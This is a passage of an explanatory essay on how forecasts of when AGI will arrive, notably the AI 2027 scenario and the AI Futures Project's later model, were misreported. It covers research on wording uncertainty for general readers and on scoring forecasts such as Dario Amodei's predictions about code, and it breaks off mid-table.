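The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 to make it more engaging, explained the choice of year in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing but had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Kokotajlo presumably thought the fast case likelier than that, given his median.

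But the scenario's front page called the story "our best guess" and added, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". Someone who read only that page had good reason to think the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

The details of the story were less likely than its date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop. If the timing had a 20% chance and was independent of the goals, the chance of both coming true would be only 2% to 4%.

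Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future either. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. The authors tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they probably still included too few surprises.

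### Three errors in January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It gave later dates for full coding automation than the model released with the scenario. Several outlets reported this as a postponement of the apocalypse. Later in January the group listed three kinds of error in the coverage.

The group accuses The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident of 2027. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the scenario extinction comes in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The Mirror's headline promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End". The updated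 model gives no new date for the end of humanity, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly notes.

The Independent's own headline says that an "expert warns in 'doom timeline'", as if the expert had helped to write the forecast. The warning came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the newspaper that he disagreed with the timeline. His warning was also conditional on people failing to make AI safe.

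The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror compared 2027, the modal year of the old forecast, with the new model's result when every input was set to its median. The Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median. Both comparisons use a mode for the old forecast and a different statistic for the new one, which can make an unchanged forecast appear to move.

**Attributing one author's settings to another.** The model's website lets visitors enter their own assumptions, and at first it showed dates based on Lifland's. The group says that The Guardian, The Independent, the Post and the Mirror all presented these dates as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029, while Lifland's was 2032. Lifland told AXRP that a label beside the charts identified whose numbers they were, but that Kokotajlo is the more prominent of the two. The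 website now shows Kokotajlo's settings by default.

The third complaint is a little harsh on The Independent, which attributed its dates to the group's model and separately quoted Kokotajlo's own "around 2030". But the article presented his quotation as the explanation for the model's new dates, so a reader could easily have confused his estimate with the model's.

### What 2034 stood for

The figure that lasted longest was 2034. The Independent reported it as the new model's date for superintelligence, and TechCentral.ie reported the same date, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s. Neither gave 2034 as a date for AGI. The group sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than for AGI, because a superintelligence has to beat the best humans by twice as much as they beat the median professional.

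The group's account of the errors suggests that 2034 came from the website's default display. If so, the two years in the headlines had almost nothing in common:

| | 2027 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The scenario's whole run, from coding automation to superintelligence | Superintelligence only |
| Whose number | Kokotajlo's | The model's, with Lifland's settings |
| Type of number | Most likely year | Result when every setting is at its median |

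The last row can mislead, because setting every input to its median doesn't usually give the median date. Suppose that coding automation is equally likely to take one, two or six years, and that superintelligence is equally likely to take one, two or six years more. The median of each wait is two years, so using the medians gives four years. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven years. A long delay at either stage makes the total long, while a quick stage saves only a year.

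Something similar seems to have happened with the real model. In January 2026, Lifland's personal median for AGI was January 2035, which he said was a year and a half earlier than the model's output. With his settings, the model's median for AGI was therefore around mid-2036. Yet the same model apparently displayed 2034 for superintelligence, a harder milestone. So 2034 was neither man's median for AGI, nor the model's.

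Searching the group's December post for 2034 adds to the confusion. In that post, 2034 is the year coding would be automated under Kokotajlo's settings if AI's time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, which isn't the assumption he prefers. It is also the AGI date from GATE, a separate model built by Epoch.

### The comparison done properly

To measure how much someone has changed their mind, a reporter needs two forecasts that the person made at different times, both for the same event and both giving the same type of number, such as a median. The AI Futures Project has published the medians, and Lifland gave the modal years to AXRP in early 2026. Here, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the group's charts.

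| | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| Most likely year, for both | 2027 or close to it | 2028 or 2029 | One or two years later |

Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years, while "from 2027 to 2034" implies seven. The Post's other comparison, between 2027 and his new median, would give three or four years. That is closer, but only because two differences between the numbers happened to be small.

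Even the corrected figure is approximate, because the group reconstructed Kokotajlo's history from remarks about slightly different events. The entry for April 2025 is his median for "the intelligence explosion", while one from 2023 concerns the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The size of the change also depends on the starting date. His median was still 2027 in January 2025, so a writer who started the comparison there could honestly report a change of about three and a half years. Mistakes about the starting point also appear in sympathetic, unhurried coverage. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, but Kokotajlo had made that change two months before publication.

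A report of a new date can also give the wrong reason for the change. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change in its model's dates to better modelling, although Kokotajlo did say that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. A headline such as "AI progress slows" would therefore have been misleading. With Lifland's settings, the date for a "superhuman coder" moved back by about five years, and only about one of those came from new estimates of inputs such as the time-horizon trend. About two came from expecting less help from AI before it can fully automate coding. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that improvements in software never get harder to find. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, and the last from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.

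### The same error in October

On 12 October 2026, Auton AI News, a small website, published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). The article is useful here only as an example of how a forecast can be distorted over nine months of copying. Voss writes that in January Kokotajlo revised his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034". But 2027 wasn't his median when the scenario came out, and 2034 wasn't his date for AGI. In the next paragraph, Voss gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, as the original coverage did.

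By October the headline also had the direction of change wrong. Kokotajlo's median had already moved earlier, to mid-2029, in April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August shortened the group's timelines slightly further. A reader who believed the headline would have put his date about five years too late and wrongly thought he was becoming more sceptical.

A correction could easily introduce a new error by confusing two milestones. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo about the group's next scenario, give his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. That is a different milestone from AGI, so someone who compared that date with the 2034 headline could wrongly report that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast six years earlier.

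### The argument over the title

Critics of the title, including people who share the authors' fears about AI, say that readers were bound to take a year on the cover as a prediction. They argue that more disclaimers wouldn't have helped, because the charts, footnotes and research supplements made the story look so precise. They also worry that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, the public may put AI safety in the same category as the 2012 apocalypse. Some would have preferred a story set in 2029 or 2030, nearer to the authors' median forecasts.

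The authors reply that 2027 was plausible, and that the lead author considered it the most likely single year. Moving the story back a year would have required a lot of rewriting without changing its lessons. Their defenders add that people deserve to hear about a grave danger that could come early, even if it probably won't. Lifland told AXRP that the name helped draw more attention to the date than the team had expected, and that some readers focused on exactly 2027. He still thinks the scenario moved many people in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly. Kokotajlo has since said that another title the team considered, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

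The authors are right that a one-in-five chance of something this serious is worth a warning. People insure their houses against much smaller risks. That is a reason to write about 2027, but it doesn't settle how to label the result. A title that gives the year without the odds leaves readers unable to tell a warning from a prediction, and the phrase "our best guess" pushed them towards reading it as a prediction.

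The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame. It calls the comparison of old modes with new medians wrong "but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently. At the launch, the fact that 2027 was earlier than the median appeared in a footnote. On 22 November 2025, weeks before the January articles, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A reporter who read the note would have known not to treat 2027 as a median, but would still have had to search for the right number because the note didn't give the medians.

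Neither side has been proved right yet. Since the group shortened its timelines in November 2026, the year in the title has looked more plausible than it did when newspapers were reporting that the date had been pushed back. If 2027 passes without AGI, that won't refute a forecast that gave the fast case a one-in-five chance, but it will test the critics' claim about how the public reacts.

### Rules for a shorter version

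A claim that someone has moved a date from one year to another needs two numbers with the same forecaster, event and type, along with when the forecaster gave each one. If no old figure of the right type exists, a report can give the new forecast but shouldn't claim a change. It also matters whether a number is a model's output or a person's considered view, because no standard correction converts one into the other. In January 2026, Lifland's median for coding automation was about a year and a half later than his model's output, but his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's.

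A story that names a year for AGI should also give the chance that AGI won't arrive by then. In early 2026, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so a story that mentions 2027 should also say that Kokotajlo saw about an 80% chance that it wouldn't. Adding that clause would have prevented the false impression of confidence in the January headlines.

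A summary should give at least two points of the distribution, because the median can stay the same while the rest of the forecast changes. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median at the model's estimate but raised the chances of both very early and very late arrival. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

The second point should usually be on the late side, because a single date misleads readers most about how late arrival could be. Lifland's forecast for coding automation that month had a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. "About 2032, give or take five years" would sound cautious but badly misstate his forecast. If space allows only two numbers, the median and the 90% date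 show more of his uncertainty than the median and the 10% date. An official deciding how soon to prepare may also need the 10% date.

**A summary should label a scenario as a scenario.** It should also state whether the scenario shows a likely future, a fast case or a future that its authors want. In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and making AI companies more open. Rodriguez and Cox explain that it is a proposal and not a prediction. Someone who had seen only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could reasonably conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

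## Wording a forecast for general readers

Writers often leave out a forecast's range because they fear it will make the experts look incompetent. Psychologists have tested whether it does, though mostly with measurable facts.

### Whether a range costs trust

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, participants read a short text that gave one figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, and a third read instead that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

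| | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either kind of trust, while the sentence lowered both. When the researchers pooled the four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number, but only about a quarter as much as the sentence did.

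The third experiment compared more ways of wording the same statistic. A range printed beside the central figure did not significantly lower trust in the number, but a range on its own did. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't affect trust, apparently because readers didn't notice that it signalled uncertainty. Few readers would therefore take "an estimated arrival date of 2050" as a warning that the date is uncertain.

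In October 2019 the BBC randomly showed its readers one of three versions of a story about unemployment. The versions gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, but it didn't change readers' trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These results come from 1,531 people who chose to take a survey, nearly three-quarters of whom were men.

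None of the five studies found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. Readers may also react in opposite ways, which an average can hide. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Two later studies come closer to forecasting. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries and got similar results. They then showed some of 2,309 people in Britain a projection that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Adding the range, 371 to 1,081, had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. Adding a sentence that admitted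 uncertainty lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

The other study, *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, 2024), tested how people react when a result turns out worse than forecast. It surveyed 2,165 UK adults on 22 December 2020 about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Participants read the manufacturer's estimate of either its effectiveness or its safety. Some saw one figure, some also saw a range, and some saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could give an exact figure. Later in the survey, everyone in the comparison read an update that put the true result at the bad end of that range.

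At first, admitting uncertainty didn't make people less willing to have the vaccine. Its only significant negative effect was that people who had read the explanation rated the vaccine's safety 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen one figure. The result for safety was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance. The range did little to protect people's ratings of the vaccine itself.

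### What readers make of "likely"

Many organisations that publish forecasts use words such as "likely" to avoid false precision. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls telling a senior State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

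Kent responded with a table that set "probable" at about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" at about 93%. He wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". Colleagues whom Kent nicknamed "poets" thought the table gave language a bogus precision, and it never became compulsory. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

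The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has an official table in which "likely" means a chance above 66% and "very likely" a chance above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what range of probabilities the panel's authors had meant in 13 sentences. Two of the 65 people who had no table gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with four of the 67 who could open the table at any time. This test is strict, and about two-thirds of each group gave ranges that were partly right. But most people put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order.

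*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so "very likely" sounded less likely and "very unlikely" sounded more likely. Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of people who read the terms as intended from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends always printing a numerical range with the word and changing the official ranges to match ordinary usage.

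Organizations define "likely" differently, so a writer can't assume that readers know which definition applies. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the IPCC and 60% to 90% at NATO. *Verbal probabilities* reports that people also interpret such words differently depending on how severe the consequences are. This is a problem for AGI forecasts because some readers associate AGI with human extinction.

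### How far the results carry over to AGI

The findings about words probably carry over best to AGI forecasts. They concern ordinary language, and Kent's example, a possible invasion of Yugoslavia, was also a one-off event whose odds nobody could calculate. However, people might disagree about whether AGI has arrived, while everyone would have recognised an invasion.

The findings about trust are less secure. A range for unemployment comes from the known error of a survey, while a range for AGI consists of people's judgements. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* notes that van der Bles and colleagues didn't test statements of how likely someone thinks a belief is to be true. Stedtnitz and colleagues also cite research showing that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

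The width of the range may be a smaller problem. The unemployment range in the first British experiment ran only 5% either side of the estimate. But the projection of COVID-19 deaths didn't significantly reduce trust, even though its range ran from 37% below the central figure to 83% above it. LEAP's conditional median is 2050, with a middle range of 2039 to 2065. Measured in years from 2026, that range runs from 46% below the median to 63% above it. This comparison understates LEAP's uncertainty, because its range covers half of the probability, while the range for deaths covered 95%.

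The main limit on applying the vaccine result to AGI forecasts is that AGI has no agreed definition. Participants in the vaccine study saw exactly how the result compared with the forecast, only minutes after reading it. In 2039 people may still be arguing about whether AGI exists, and by then many will remember the year in a headline but not the range beneath it. *Understanding Uncertainty* (Mcmahon, 2025) registers an Oxford trial to test directly whether communicating uncertainty affects a forecaster's credibility after the data turn out differently. The registry entry, last updated in June 2025, gives no results.

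### Broad timelines and the charge of vagueness

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and accept a very wide range of dates. Informed people from different fields still disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many experts also have wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, gave a 10% chance that AI matching top experts would take more than 25 years. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three to 100 years away.

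The first step is weaker than the second. Disagreement is a good reason for an outsider to give weight to a range of forecasts, but an expert who has studied the other side's evidence may have reason to discount it. The second step is enough to decide how to report these forecasts, because it concerns what the forecasters believe. Ord points out that almost everyone would hear "four years" as something like three to five years, and that people feel entitled to complain once a named year arrives.

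A reader of the essay objected that this advice is hard to follow in conversation. He said most people don't think in distributions, and his friends had found it uselessly vague when he told them AGI could well come "between 2030 and 2040". Ord admitted he didn't yet know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

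That wording is better than a bare range because it separates a possibility from an expectation. But "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%, the same fault Kent found in "serious possibility". "Leading forecasters" also covers people who disagree. Kokotajlo would accept the sentence, but LEAP's typical expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. "Between 2030 and 2040" is too narrow for that expert's forecast, which has most of its probability outside those years.

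Another reader proposed giving three dates, by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of AGI. American universities describe their students' test scores in a similar way, and families seem to manage. The objector replied that three dates would confuse more than nine in ten people he knew, so someone else suggested dropping the middle one. The British experiments give a reason to keep it, since a range reduced trust more when it had no central figure. They don't show that readers understand what the outer dates mean. Stedtnitz and colleagues think many people read a range as the best and worst cases. That would be a serious mistake here, because the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive between the outer dates.

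Familiar units may work better than percentiles. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. LEAP's figures happen to divide even more neatly. Once the chance that AGI doesn't come this century is included, the typical expert's answers amount to five outcomes with roughly equal chances:

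- AGI arrives by 2039.
- It arrives between 2040 and 2050.
- It arrives between 2051 and 2065.
- It arrives later this century.
- It doesn't arrive this century.

People can say this wording aloud without a chart or the word "distribution". Nobody has tested it on readers, but it at least avoids the two known problems: using a probability word without a number, and giving a range that looks like a set of limits.

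### A headline, a sentence and a paragraph

The examples below use the Forecasting Research Institute's figures from LEAP's spring 2026 survey. They use "desk jobs" for occupations that LEAP calls "mainly non-physical", which is close enough for a headline.

| | Faulty | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | AGI will arrive by 2050, experts predict | AI has about a 20% chance of mastering all desk jobs by 2039 and 80% by 2100, experts say |
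| Sentence | Experts believe AI could possibly replace human workers between 2039 and 2065. | In a spring 2026 survey, the typical AI expert saw about a one-in-five chance that AI would outperform most professionals in every desk job by 2039 and a one-in-five chance that it wouldn't this century, though some forecasters expect similar AI within a few years. |

The faulty headline presents a conditional median as a promise and doesn't define AGI. The better headline has no room to mention that forecasters disagree, so the first sentence of the story has to include this.

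The faulty sentence describes a different event from the one in the survey, since AI could outperform workers without replacing them, and the survey left out physical work. It also uses "possibly" instead of giving a probability. The typical expert gives only about a 40% chance that the event will happen between the two years, but the range looks like the full span of expert opinion.

Here is a faulty paragraph:

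> Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Expert forecasts range from 2039 to 2065, and some insiders believe it is much closer.

This wording has several problems, although it sounds balanced and cautious. The range shows one typical expert's uncertainty, not a division among experts. "Some insiders" could be anyone, and the survey has no name or date. The last sentence is the kind of general admission that lowered trust in the experiments, and it gives readers no idea how likely an early or late arrival is.

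A better version would be:

> Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expressed decades of uncertainty about when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert's answers imply that the chance of such a system being on sale at a competitive price is about 20% by 2039, about 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, with about a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives a date of 2050, assuming the system arrives before 2100. The percentages here don't make that assumption. Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. In November, members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, if nobody deliberately slows its development. Their definition differs from the survey's, and they had seen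 newer evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

The phrase "at a competitive price" simplifies LEAP's cost limit, which a specialist publication should print in full. An editor who needs to shorten the paragraph could first cut the sentence about approximation, as long as the word "about" stays. An editor who keeps "35% to 65%" also has to keep the assumption about slowing development.

### Keeping both halves of a quotation

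"Possibly within a few years, possibly decades" is an honest summary of many forecasts, but it's easy to quote only half of it. Each half makes sense alone, so one outlet can accurately quote the first and another the second.

A forecast worded as a comparison is harder to quote in part, because neither half is a complete claim without the other. Going by the forecast that Ord describes, Kokotajlo could have said, "It's as likely to come within a year as to take more than 25." LEAP's typical expert could say that AGI is "as likely to come by 2050 as to come after 2065 or never", because each side has a chance of about 40%. But a comparison doesn't show how likely either outcome is, since two outcomes can be equally likely at 5% each or at 45% each. If there's time for a second sentence, it should give the number.

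Before an interview, speakers can test a line by deleting everything after each comma and asking whether they would stand by what remains. "It could be here by 2030, although I think that's unlikely" fails because the cut removes the speaker's doubt. A better wording is "I'd put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at one in ten", since removing the odds would leave an incomplete sentence.

If an interviewer wants one year, the speaker should give the year at which their odds reach 50% and say what it means in the same clause. Someone relaying LEAP's results might say, "The typical expert reaches even odds in the late 2050s, so it's as likely to be later than that as earlier." If a programme uses only "the late 2050s", it still reports the middle of the forecast. The speaker can also explain that a single year is a poor answer because, on LEAP's figures, the average year in the 2040s has less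 than a 2% chance of being the year AGI arrives.

Interviewers often suggest a year themselves. If a guest is asked "Could AGI arrive by 2030?" and answers "Yes, it's possible", the headline may report that they predict AGI by 2030. It's safer for the guest to give a probability or say they don't have one. Sending the reporter the same answer in writing afterwards makes a misquotation less likely and easier to correct.

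### Leading with the early date

Some people who accept these wide ranges still think a warning should begin with the early end of the range. AGI would be most dangerous if it came soon, because governments would be least prepared, and laws take years to write. Ord makes a comparison that supports this view. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't.

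But Ord also worries that if a named year passes without the forecast coming true, people may dismiss both the speaker who got attention by naming it and the wider community that shares the speaker's concerns. He expects some of this in 2027 because of how outlets reported *AI 2027*. Critics of AI companies add that companies can use "it's coming soon" as an excuse to build faster, on the grounds that a responsible company should get there first.

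The possibility that AGI will arrive early can justify preparing now, without anyone exaggerating the odds. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on preparations that would prevent £10 billion of harm if AGI arrived by 2039 and would otherwise be wasted. The spending is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%, and LEAP's typical expert puts it at about 20%. An official can make that case by saying there is a "one in five" chance of AGI by 2039. An official who said AGI would arrive by then would, on that estimate, have a four in five chance of looking wrong.

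There is little evidence on whether forecasters should give a range or a single early date. The vaccine study suggests that stating a range in advance reduces later disappointment, but nobody has shown how much credibility an AGI forecaster loses when a predicted date passes without AGI. A single early date seems to have little benefit, since telling people that mass job losses would come sooner didn't increase their support for policies to deal with them.

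Experts can also worry too much about their credibility. If they protect their reputations by playing down a 20% chance of early AGI, and it then arrives early, the harm could be permanent, whereas a damaged reputation can recover. When readers or officials face a decision that depends on the possibility of early arrival, that possibility and its odds belong in the same sentence near the top of the story.

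For some forecasters, an early date is the central estimate. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 should lead with 2028, because a later year chosen to sound moderate would misreport what they believe.

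## Keeping score and correcting the record

A missed date should count against a forecaster's credibility only if someone wrote down the forecast. A useful record includes the event, the date by which it should happen, the probability, who made the forecast and when, and where to find the original wording. It should also note any assumptions and, if the event is measurable, whose measurement will determine whether it happened.

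Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made three forecasts in one conversation in March 2025. The transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, contains enough detail to log them:

| Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of "the code" | June to September 2025 | None given ("I think") |
| AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | None given ("may") |
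| AI is as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | "maybe 70 or 80 percent" |

Only the third came with odds. Amodei gave a loose date, "two years, three years, maybe four", so a cautious entry would be 75% by March 2029. That is one reading of his words, so a log should quote them beside the entry to let others disagree with it.

### Scoring a probability

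The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For AGI arriving in 2027, three forecasters might score as follows:

| Chance given to 2027 | Score if AGI arrives that year | Score if it doesn't |
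|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If the real chance is 15%, a forecaster who says 15% will score 0.13 on average. Saying 0% worsens the average to 0.15, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25.

A single result is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. Suppose a good forecaster's 80% events happen 80% of the time, while a bad forecaster's happen only half the time. A miss is then 2.5 times as likely from the bad forecaster, at 50% rather than 20%. After one miss, someone who started out undecided should be about 71% sure that the forecaster is bad, which leaves a 29% chance that a good forecaster was unlucky. After 20 such forecasts with ten misses, the odds are about 87 to 1 that the forecaster is bad. With only four misses, the odds are about 47 to 1 that the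 forecaster is good.

Those odds assume that the 20 events are independent. Forecasts about AI often aren't, since one unexpectedly good model can settle a dozen of them in the same week.

### Too early, then too late

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Machines could not do this by 1985, and Simon had given no odds that might have made his error less severe.

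In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and the predictions current in 2012 were much like earlier ones that had already failed. The collection probably favours bold predictions, because it contains only those somebody thought worth keeping. The pattern is still a good reason to be suspicious of any date about 20 years away. The LEAP panel's date of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, was 24 years away when the panel gave it.

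More recent forecasts about specific tests have often erred in the other direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave probabilities of 21% to 44% to results on AI benchmarks that then occurred. Superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%. The resulting Brier scores were 0.31 to 0.62 for the experts and 0.64 to 0.86 for the superforecasters, so both groups would have done better by saying 50% each time. The questions were few and related, so one surprise about language models could have thrown off all the forecasts. The superforecasters' record in other fields still counts, but these results show that it didn't carry over to AI.

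LEAP's panel may be repeating the mistake. In spring 2026 its experts and superforecasters expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, the time horizon would rise from METR's measurement to the panel's forecast in two or three weeks and reach about 12 hours by the end of December.

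That is an extrapolation, but later evidence supports it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally beat an early version of its predecessor, the one behind the May figure, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities with those tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The panel's medians were therefore almost certainly too low. But outcomes should exceed a median half the time, so scoring the panel properly would require the panellists' full ranges.

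According to the same update, models remained weak at tasks needing judgement. They were asked to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers and produced none that the staff considered useful. Someone who had forecast rapid progress in coding and slow progress in research judgement would have done well on both, but a single verdict of "underestimated" would hide this.

A measure can also stop being reliable before a forecast comes due. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. By May METR was warning, in a notice on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Nearly all of Cotra's range was above that limit, so her careful forecast would have been nearly impossible to score without new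 tasks. A log entry should specify what happens to the forecast if the measure changes.

Cotra revised her forecast in early March, before the outcome was known. She had seen that Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. She announced that her forecast was much too conservative and that she now expected over 100 hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, experts also underestimated progress, and those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies. Todd says he underestimated progress too, and suggests reading an AI executive's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

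"Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) mention a survey in which forecasters expected AI to score 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best result was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

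Amodei's forecast about code is a good test of Todd's rule and of scoring in general. He said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", "I think we'll be there in three to six months", so the deadline was September 2025 at the latest. For 12 months ahead, he said only that "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code.

He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant Anthropic's, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy, so he may have meant everyone's. Fortune (2025) interpreted it as everyone's code and reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced". A photo caption on the same page dropped the "may" from the other forecast and said AI would be writing all code within a year.

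In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the first answer.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the forecast had probably failed, even on the generous assumption that it was about Anthropic alone. The post relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so its figures are estimates. The result depends on what counts:

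| Which code | By the September 2025 deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
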